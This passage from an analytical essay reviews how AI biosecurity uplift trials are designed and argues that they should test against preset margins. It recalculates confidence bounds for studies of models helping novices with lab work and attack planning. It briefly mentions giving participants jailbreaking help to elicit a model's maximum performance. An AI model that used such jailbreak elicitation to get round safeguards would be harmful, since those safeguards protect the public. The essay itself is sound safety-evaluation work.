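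The cell-culture result is also close to the threshold for significance, with p = 0.059 on the exact test. The researchers had registered a two-proportion z-test but switched before they knew who was in which group, because they had too few successes for it. Successes were plentiful in cell culture, though, and a recalculated z-test there gives p = 0.042. The choice of test determines whether the result would be reported as showing that AI helped novices grow cells, but it hardly affects the upper bound, which is 26 points by either Newcombe's method or the Wald method. Among people who followed the protocol, the bound is 30 points.

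Other results in the trial point towards some uplift. People with the models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, in fewer attempts. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the model group succeeded. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that AI access helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These are probabilities that uplift is above zero, so they don't establish whether it is above or below a margin.

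The paper concludes that access to the models was associated with a modest benefit but "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex laboratory procedures. The data support the second claim if "substantially" means a gain of 10 or 15 percentage points in completing the whole sequence. They don't support it if a doubling counts as substantial, or if cell culture alone counts as a complex procedure.

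### The claim to rule out effects above 2.6-fold

In their discussion, Hong and colleagues also make the kind of statement a reversed test would produce. They write that average uplift on a task is probably modest and that their data exclude effects above 2.6-fold. The 2.6 comes from a separate calculation, and its closeness to the 2.62 at the end of the interval for the core sequence is a coincidence.

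The calculation uses a Bayesian model that the researchers fitted after seeing how few people succeeded. The model combines results from all five tasks, allows for differences in skill between people, and uses data from the other tasks to inform each task's estimate. It then predicts the effect on a hypothetical new task similar to these. The best estimate is 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its priors, there is about a 2.5% probability that the ratio is above 2.62.

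Publishing this limit was useful because readers can see that the researchers don't claim to have excluded a doubling, which they could easily miss in a report that gave only p-values. But the limit differs from a non-inferiority result in a few ways.

The 2.6 figure is the upper end of the interval, so it reflects the trial's precision, not a judgement about how much uplift would be tolerable. A company that later adopted 2.6-fold as its margin and cited this trial would be choosing its margin after seeing the data.

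The limit also applies to a typical task, and the tasks vary widely. When 78% of people can pipette accurately with only the internet, the ratio can't exceed about 1.3 even if everyone with a model succeeds. Including such easy tasks in the average lowers the ratio but gives no evidence about hard tasks. For RNA measurement, the trial's own interval extends up to 4.43.

Borrowing information between tasks can change the direction of an estimate. Fewer people completed the core sequence with the AI models than without them, a ratio of 0.79, but the Bayesian model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is reasonable if the AI models' help on the other tasks is good evidence about the core sequence. It relies heavily on that assumption because there were only nine successes. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the Bayesian model, which gave broadly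 similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

A team planning a new trial could make better use of the same kind of model by registering the model, the priors and the margin in advance, and by stating whether the margin applies to an average task or to the one where the AI helps most.

### A rule that makes "no uplift" the default

Of the studies described here, Gupta and colleagues' study comes closest to having a margin, because its framework specifies how large an uplift must be to count as material. The study tested a pre-release Amazon model with 527 novices, who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked for a day with an ordinary search engine. A second did the same, then spent another day improving their plans with the model. A third had the model from the start. Experts who didn't know which plans had AI help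 scored every stage of each plan on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

This arrangement allows two comparisons. The first is between plans written from scratch with and without the model. The second is between people's first-day plans and their revised versions. The team declares material uplift if at least one metric meets both of these conditions in both comparisons:

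- The difference is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The difference is at least 10% of the metric's range.

An overall finding of uplift also requires the model to meet other criteria, including expert-level instruction and plans that graders think likely enough to succeed.

Under this rule, a model is presumed to have no material uplift until shown otherwise. The team says it uses the double requirement to be confident that any uplift it reports is substantive and not statistical noise. This protects the developer from a false alarm, whereas a reversed test at the same 10% would protect the public from false reassurance. The two tests can give very different answers for the same model.

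The following table shows how large this difference is for one metric scored from 0 to 100. It uses the group sizes from the biology comparison of plans written from scratch (49 people with the model and 90 without) and assumes a standard deviation of 20 points. The middle column applies only the 10% size condition to one comparison. All figures are recalculated.

| True uplift | Observed uplift falls short of 10 points, so the rule finds nothing material | Reversed test shows uplift below 10 points |
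|---|---|---|
| 0 points | over 99% | 88% |
| 5 points | 92% | 40% |
| 10 points | 50% | 5% |
| 15 points | 8% | 0.1% |

A model whose true effect is exactly at the cut-off fails to trigger the rule half the time on the size condition alone. The significance condition and the second comparison can only raise that rate. But the rule checks many metrics, so a model that helps on all of them has many chances to trigger it.

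Like any superiority test, the rule is also easier to pass when the study is smaller. With ten people per group and the same standard deviation, a true uplift of 15 points would not reach significance in about two-thirds of studies, even without the correction. The Amazon-led team found material uplift in the radiological domain, added safeguards, and reports that results from follow-up testing under the same framework no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is reassuring only to the extent that the follow-up was large enough to detect any remaining uplift.

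Requiring both comparisons creates another gap. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, and the effect approached the material threshold, but the study found no technical uplift. A model that was excellent at correcting plans but didn't help people start them could never trigger the rule. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift can move in opposite directions, which is a good argument for judging each separately.

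### Whether the biology groups could have passed

The team found no material uplift in biology. Whether the same data would pass a reversed test at 10% depends on the standard deviation and the observed difference for each metric. With 49 and 90 people, the upper bound is the observed uplift plus 0.29 standard deviations, which gives the following recalculated limits for a scale from 0 to 100:

| Observed uplift | Largest standard deviation at which the model passes |
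|---|---|
| 0 points | 34 |
| 3 points | 24 |
| 5 points | 17 |
| 8 points | 7 |

The written results omit the standard deviations, so for most metrics a recalculation can only give these limits. They are not hard to meet when the observed uplift is small. Averaging each plan's score over several graders reduces the noise, although two graders could differ by almost 30 points on a likelihood before the team brought in another grader. A reversed test planned in advance would need a standard deviation of about 22 points or less to have 80% power to clear a model with no uplift. The biology groups were therefore probably large enough to test one metric against a 10% margin, but clearing the model on every metric would be harder.

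For one metric, the recalculated upper bound is almost certainly below 10 points, whatever the standard deviation was. Technical graders gave biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. A chance can't be below zero, so the observed uplift was at most 2.6 points. Even with the largest standard deviation that an average of 2.6% allows, the usual formula gives an upper bound of about 6 points.

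That pass would mean very little. A rise from 0.26% to 2.6% would be tenfold but count as only 2.3 percentage points. A test with a margin of 10% of the range can't detect an increase in a rare outcome, whichever hypothesis is the null. For mass casualties, almost any model would pass if the graders thought its plans were unlikely to succeed.

The comparison of first-day and revised plans has a different weakness, which is that no group revised its plans without the model. The people who revised had both the model and four more hours of work, so some of any improvement must come from the extra time. This inflates the apparent uplift and makes a reversed test harder to pass, so the error is on the cautious side.

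### Studies that found uplift

A study that finds statistically significant uplift may still fail to show that the uplift is meaningful. Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and that access to the models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

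These two results don't quite match, because 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The paper labels its interval as an odds ratio interval, and 4.16 fits the accuracies much better if it is also an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. Gupta and colleagues repeat the figure as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

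Converting the interval in the same way allows the study to be compared with a margin in points. If baseline accuracy is 5%, odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87 correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%. The recalculated uplift is about 13 points, with an interval from 7 to 22 (ignoring the uncertainty in the baseline). With a margin of 5 points, the study shows meaningful uplift. With a margin of 10 or 15, it is inconclusive, which a reader could not tell from "4.16 times" alone.

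The interval also comes from fewer people than the number of tasks suggests. The study had 57 participants, but six of its eight sets of tasks (206 questions in total) went to the same ten people, who had no scientific background. These ten alternated between having the models and not having them from one task to the next. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the two sets of coding tasks, with each person either having the models throughout or not having them at all. The ten people's many answers give a good idea of how much the models helped them, but a much weaker idea of how much the models would help other novices.

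The differences on individual task sets are too large for this to explain. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score was 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without. On a test about handling human pathogens, it was 41.3% with them and 10.4% without. Experts scored higher than assisted novices only on the molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%. A developer who wanted to show that assisted novices fall at least 10 points short of experts would fail even on that test, because the observed gap is only 7.2 points.

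The reversed test is also useful where the models in this study seemed not to help. On the long virology design task, which only 15 people did, the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. If their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the recalculated upper bound would be about 14 points of uplift, even though the model group did worse. On one coding task, nobody in either group scored any points. If seven of the 15 people had the models and the task was pass or fail, no successes among seven would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

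Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues showed uplift of at least 7 points in answering hard questions and writing code, while Hong and colleagues excluded uplift above about 5 points in completing a sequence of laboratory tasks by hand. These results don't conflict, because the tasks differ. But a developer could cite either one to support the conclusion it wanted, so it should specify the task when it makes a claim about uplift.

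Anthropic's trials of its Claude 4 models also found uplift. Gupta and colleagues list average scores of 2.53 times the baseline for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each condition and no significance test. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials were about acquiring biological weapons, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

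Groups this small leave both ratios very uncertain. If we assume that each condition had nine people and a standard deviation of half its average score, the recalculated 90% interval would run from 1.7 to 3.8 for Opus 4 and from 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 would then have shown uplift above a 1.5-fold margin but not above a twofold one. Sonnet 4 would not have passed a reversed test at twofold, even though its observed ratio was well below that. In a trial of this size, it is sensible to treat an observed uplift as a warning without waiting for statistical certainty, but not to treat Sonnet 4's lower ratio as clearance.

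### The studies compared

Bounds in the fourth column are recalculated unless the table says otherwise, and they ignore any design faults.

| Study and outcome | People per group | Reported result | Uplift that the data exclude at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, viability of attack plans | 15 teams in all | No significant difference, p = 0.64 | At best, above 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations |
| OpenAI, experts' accuracy | 25 | +0.88 on a ten-point scale, not significant after correction | Above a limit between 0.88 and 1.76 points, if the footnote refers to experts |
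| OpenAI, students' accuracy | 25 | +0.25, not significant | Above 0.25 points plus 0.47 standard deviations |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 77 with models, 76 without | 5.2% against 6.6%, p = 0.759 | Above 5.4 percentage points, or above 2.2-fold |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 77 with models, 76 without | 68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059 | Above 26 percentage points |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | All five tasks pooled | 1.42-fold, estimated after the fact | Above 2.62-fold (the authors' own 97.5% limit) |
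| Gupta and colleagues, biology plans written from scratch | 49 with the model, 90 without | No material uplift | Above the observed uplift plus 0.29 standard deviations |
| Zhang and colleagues, all task sets | 57 people in all | Odds ratio of 4.16 | Above about 22 percentage points (97.5% limit); uplift is at least 7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 | 2.53-fold, no test | Above about 3.8-fold, if the standard deviation is half the average |
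| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 | 1.70-fold, no test | Above about 2.6-fold, on the same assumption |

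## Why uplift studies have rarely been designed this way

None of the studies in the table was designed to test whether uplift was smaller than a set margin. They looked for evidence of uplift, or reported scores without a test. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no uplift studies since 2024 with an equivalence or non-inferiority design, but it was a single query that left out journals, news and the wider web. Some studies also never become public, so a developer could have used such a design privately. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with researchers who had run them, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies because of security or commercial concerns.

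There are two partial exceptions. Gupta and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance, but used it to confirm uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests, with limits set beforehand, whenever an uplift study finds no significant difference, but it reports no study that followed this advice. The advice also doesn't cover a large study that finds significant uplift well below the margin. Researchers should test whether uplift is below the margin whatever the superiority test shows.

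Equivalence testing has been used elsewhere in AI research. Ferrara's study of introspection used an equivalence test, and *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends its margin by comparing it with those of large clinical trials. One of these trials, CAP-IT, tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. Its margin was 8 percentage points, and the 90% interval ran from −3.8 to 3.9. The reason uplift studies have rarely used this method must therefore be more specific to those studies.

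### Nobody has agreed on a margin

A superiority test can always use zero effect as its null hypothesis, but an equivalence or non-inferiority test requires researchers to choose a margin first. In 2024, OpenAI had no figure for a meaningful effect and expected the dangerous level of uplift to change as the technology for turning information into physical threats became easier to get. It used a superiority test even though it thought false negatives might be worse than false positives.

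OpenAI may have chosen this test because it had no margin, but it did not say so. The lack of a margin also can't be the whole explanation, because teams have picked thresholds when they needed them. OpenAI itself treated 8 out of 10 as a worrying score. Its stated aim of building a "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution may matter as much. The designer of a tripwire has to decide what result should trigger it, but can leave open what it means if nothing does.

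Even those who recommend equivalence testing have no accepted margin. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, a model could raise that to almost 50% and stay within this margin. If the baseline is above 20%, no model could reach the margin, because five times the baseline would exceed 100%.

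### Cost, exposure and time

The $1.9 million laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to Righetti's article for METR. Righetti thinks talented staff, especially people who can run the operation, are scarcer than money. Recruitment is also slow. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and then needed four to six expert ratings of every plan.

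Most studies are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000. Suppose a study splits 110 people into two equal groups and the model gives no uplift. The model would pass a reversed test at the 5% level about 84% of the time with a margin of half a standard deviation, but only 28% of the time with a margin of a fifth of a standard deviation. It would also pass about 28% of the time with a 6.6% baseline success rate and a margin of 5 percentage points. A typical team could therefore use the design only with a wide margin.

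A larger sample also exposes more people to dangerous knowledge, which was one reason OpenAI stopped at 100 participants. It wanted to be able to repeat the study, and each repeat would expose more people, as would other developers' studies. Excluding a 5-point uplift at the 6.6% baseline would take about 650 people. A panel could reasonably decide that teaching 650 people how to carry out part of a real misuse is worse than remaining uncertain about one model, although harmless substitute tasks reduce this problem.

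Cost and exposure explain why studies are few and small, but not why researchers test the conventional null hypothesis. They could calculate an upper confidence bound from data they already have with almost no extra work.

Time is a better explanation, because it makes reassuring results in particular less useful. According to Righetti's article, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. A commenter on SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* pointed out that if one model gives uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, so the finding remains useful. A finding of no meaningful uplift doesn't carry over to the model's successor. Researchers who expect their model to be outdated by publication therefore have more reason to look for uplift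 than to try to rule it out.

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and relying on benchmarks in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls.

### What researchers' conventions encourage

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and sorted the problems reported in the interviews by the kind of validity each one threatened. The researchers left out one standard category, which covers statistical power and whether the numbers support the conclusion. Practitioners reported problems with defining effects, identifying their causes and generalising from them, not with statistical estimation.

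This is probably because problems such as changing models and cheating took up most of the practitioners' attention. They could instead have had the statistics under control, but the median sample of 110 makes that seem less likely. One expert interviewed did want researchers to estimate the size of effects instead of relying only on tests of direction. Only half of the 16 studies had a social scientist on the team, so many teams may have lacked someone trained in designing trials with human participants.

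Published advice has mostly focused on avoiding false positives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005, ten times stricter than usual, for novel claims that AI has an effect. Its reason is that the field is new and early false positives would set bad precedents. The guidelines cover every kind of AI trial, and the rule makes sense for a claim that AI speeds up programmers.

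For misuse, the same rule makes a null result less reassuring. Suppose a model's true uplift is half a standard deviation and each group has 50 people. A two-sided test at 0.05 misses the uplift about 30% of the time, and a test at 0.005 misses it more than 60% of the time.

The guidelines also call for larger samples, but this only partly solves the problem. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 0.35, with 80% power and the stricter threshold, a study needs about 218 people per group. An observed uplift of just under 0.27 standard deviations would then not reach the threshold, although its 95% upper bound would be about 0.43, more than the effect the study was designed to find.

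With that sample and a margin of 0.35 standard deviations, a reversed test would clear a model that gives no uplift about 98% of the time. Researchers could also apply the strict threshold to the reversed null hypothesis, where it would protect the public. For a margin of half a standard deviation and 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 94 people per group at 0.005, compared with 50 at 0.05.

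The guidelines contain most of what a team would need to design an equivalence or non-inferiority study. Under them, researchers should set thresholds for practical significance before the analysis and state in the abstract whether the study is a superiority, non-inferiority, equivalence or exploratory trial. But the guidelines give equivalence testing only one line, as an option to consider when the hypothesis is that there is no effect or a small one.

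Vaccaro and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They argue that harmful-uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science by having at least 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect and using lenient corrections for multiple tests. A team that read only one of these two documents could design a very different study depending on which one it read.

### Incentives

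Developers may avoid setting a margin in advance because their model could then fail to meet it. This is an inference, and the interviews provide little evidence for or against it, because only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company. The calculations in the table make it plausible. They compare the chances of an unwelcome result for a study with 50 people per group, a margin of half a standard deviation and one-sided tests at 5%.

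| True uplift | Superiority test reports uplift | Reversed test fails to clear the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| Half the margin | 35% | 65% |
| Exactly the margin | 80% | 95% |

A developer is more likely to get an unfavorable result from the reversed test than from the standard one, whatever the true uplift. Even if the model is harmless, an unfavorable result is four times as likely.

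Amazon's conduct is some evidence against this explanation. Gupta and colleagues published the finding that a pre-release Amazon model exceeded their threshold for radiological weapons. By then, the company had added adversarial examples to the model's training, updated its content filters and tested the model again, so publication probably did the company less harm than an unresolved failure would have. Developers may be more willing to commit to a limit if failing it leads to repairs and a second test instead of a cancelled release.

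Independent researchers also run superiority trials, which incentives of this kind don't explain. Hong and colleagues planned their study assuming that the models would double the success rate, and researchers naturally design studies to detect the effects they expect.

### Objections to the reversed design

A team can exclude uplift of 5 points on a laboratory task without knowing what 5 points would mean for a real attack. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI in biology. Critics could fairly worry that an exact margin makes a guess look like a measurement, but a superiority test has the same problem, because statistical significance on a laboratory task doesn't show that an effect is dangerous either. Anyone who uses either kind of study to approve a release has accepted some amount of uplift, and stating a margin makes that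 amount public. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested surveying specialists and decision-makers, before a study begins, about how well its task represents the real concern. Recording their answers in advance would make the margin easier to defend.

Another objection is that faster methods are good enough. SecureBio argues that benchmarks can rule out a risk, because a model that performs badly even after a proper attempt to elicit its abilities probably can't give the corresponding help. It estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large uplift study costs millions. Righetti's figures show a smaller difference. He estimates $0.4 million for a virology troubleshooting benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which is more than his trial cost. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model is much cheaper than repeating a trial,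 though models now surpass most benchmarks within months.

Benchmarks are most reassuring when models do badly on them, which is becoming less common. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As the laboratory trial showed, a high score doesn't prove that novices would gain much, but it means the benchmark can't be used as evidence that they wouldn't. Expert judgement is even quicker than benchmarking, but most of the experts who forecast the trial's result were surprised by it.

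SecureBio would like to combine the methods by using a few good trials to find out which benchmark scores correlate with real uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials used only for spot checks and when a forecast is worrying. This could eventually solve much of the timing problem, but fitting the regression requires many comparable trials, and SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far to be sufficiently large. To clear a model, the upper bound on its predicted uplift would also have to be below the margin, and with so few trials that bound would be very high.

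People may also conclude more from a pass than it supports. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that researchers have to restrict a study to particular routes to harm, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. SecureBio fears that readers will take a result to mean "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. Stating the margin and baseline makes a claim harder to overstate, but a company's press release may leave them out.

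The most persuasive objection is that researchers could report an estimate with its confidence interval and skip the test. The interval already shows whether a result would pass at any given margin, so the test adds no information about uplift. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on a different AI topic, reports the smallest margin that each result would have met. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds" instead of claiming equivalence, because nobody chose them in advance as the smallest effects that matter. One result, from 33 observations, was close to zero but excluded only effects beyond 0.427 standard deviations. The paper advises treating a result as inconclusive when its bound is wider than a defensible margin.

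Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies don't currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions that need a single answer. That may be true of some regulation, but Amazon made changes based on its results before releasing its model more broadly, and Anthropic used its results to help decide which safeguards to apply to Claude Opus 4. If a release depends on the result, someone has to decide beforehand how high the interval's upper bound can be. If no decision depends on the result, or nobody can defend a margin, reporting an interval is enough. This is also the easiest change for researchers to adopt now.

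Righetti thinks researchers should spend less time proving that today's AI systems are safe and more time learning how to recognise dangerous future ones. A reversed test is a poor use of $1.9 million if everyone expects the model to be obsolete in months. The test is more worthwhile for a model that a company can't withdraw, or one that many people will use for years.

### Where a claim of no meaningful uplift is still plausible

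Anthropic, the Amazon-led team, and Zhang and colleagues have each found uplift in at least one setting, so developers of the most capable models would struggle to defend a blanket claim that their models give none. Models now commonly give expert-quality answers too. In Gupta and colleagues' study, graders rated the model's instruction at expert level or above in 19% of the sampled biology conversations and 69% of the chemistry ones. Narrower claims may still hold, since that study found no material uplift in either domain.

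**Models with safeguards.** A model that gives meaningful uplift without safeguards may give little with them, as Amazon reported after retesting its own model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a test of a model's maximum performance may require giving participants help with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. In a test of safeguards, that help makes the upper bound on uplift more credible. The test no longer supports a claim of little uplift if the company loosens the filters or someone publishes a better jailbreak.

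**Weaker models.** A reassuring result may also hold for a less capable model, though it doesn't transfer to a more capable one. The laboratory trial ruled out a gain above 5.4 percentage points on its core sequence for people using leading models from mid-2025. A model that is worse at everything relevant would presumably help similar people no more than that on the same tasks. Benchmarks could support the comparison, provided the weaker model doesn't refuse less often. Even an unchanged model may need retesting as people become better at using AI.

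Besides thresholds for helping novices, some company policies set one for helping skilled people create new kinds of weapon. A model could give novices substantial help with known methods and still add little for specialists. Righetti expects trials with specialists to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Excluding an uplift of half a standard deviation would take about 50 teams with the model and 50 without. Until someone runs such a trial, developers who claim that a model gives specialists no meaningful uplift will have to rely mostly on benchmarks and expert opinion.
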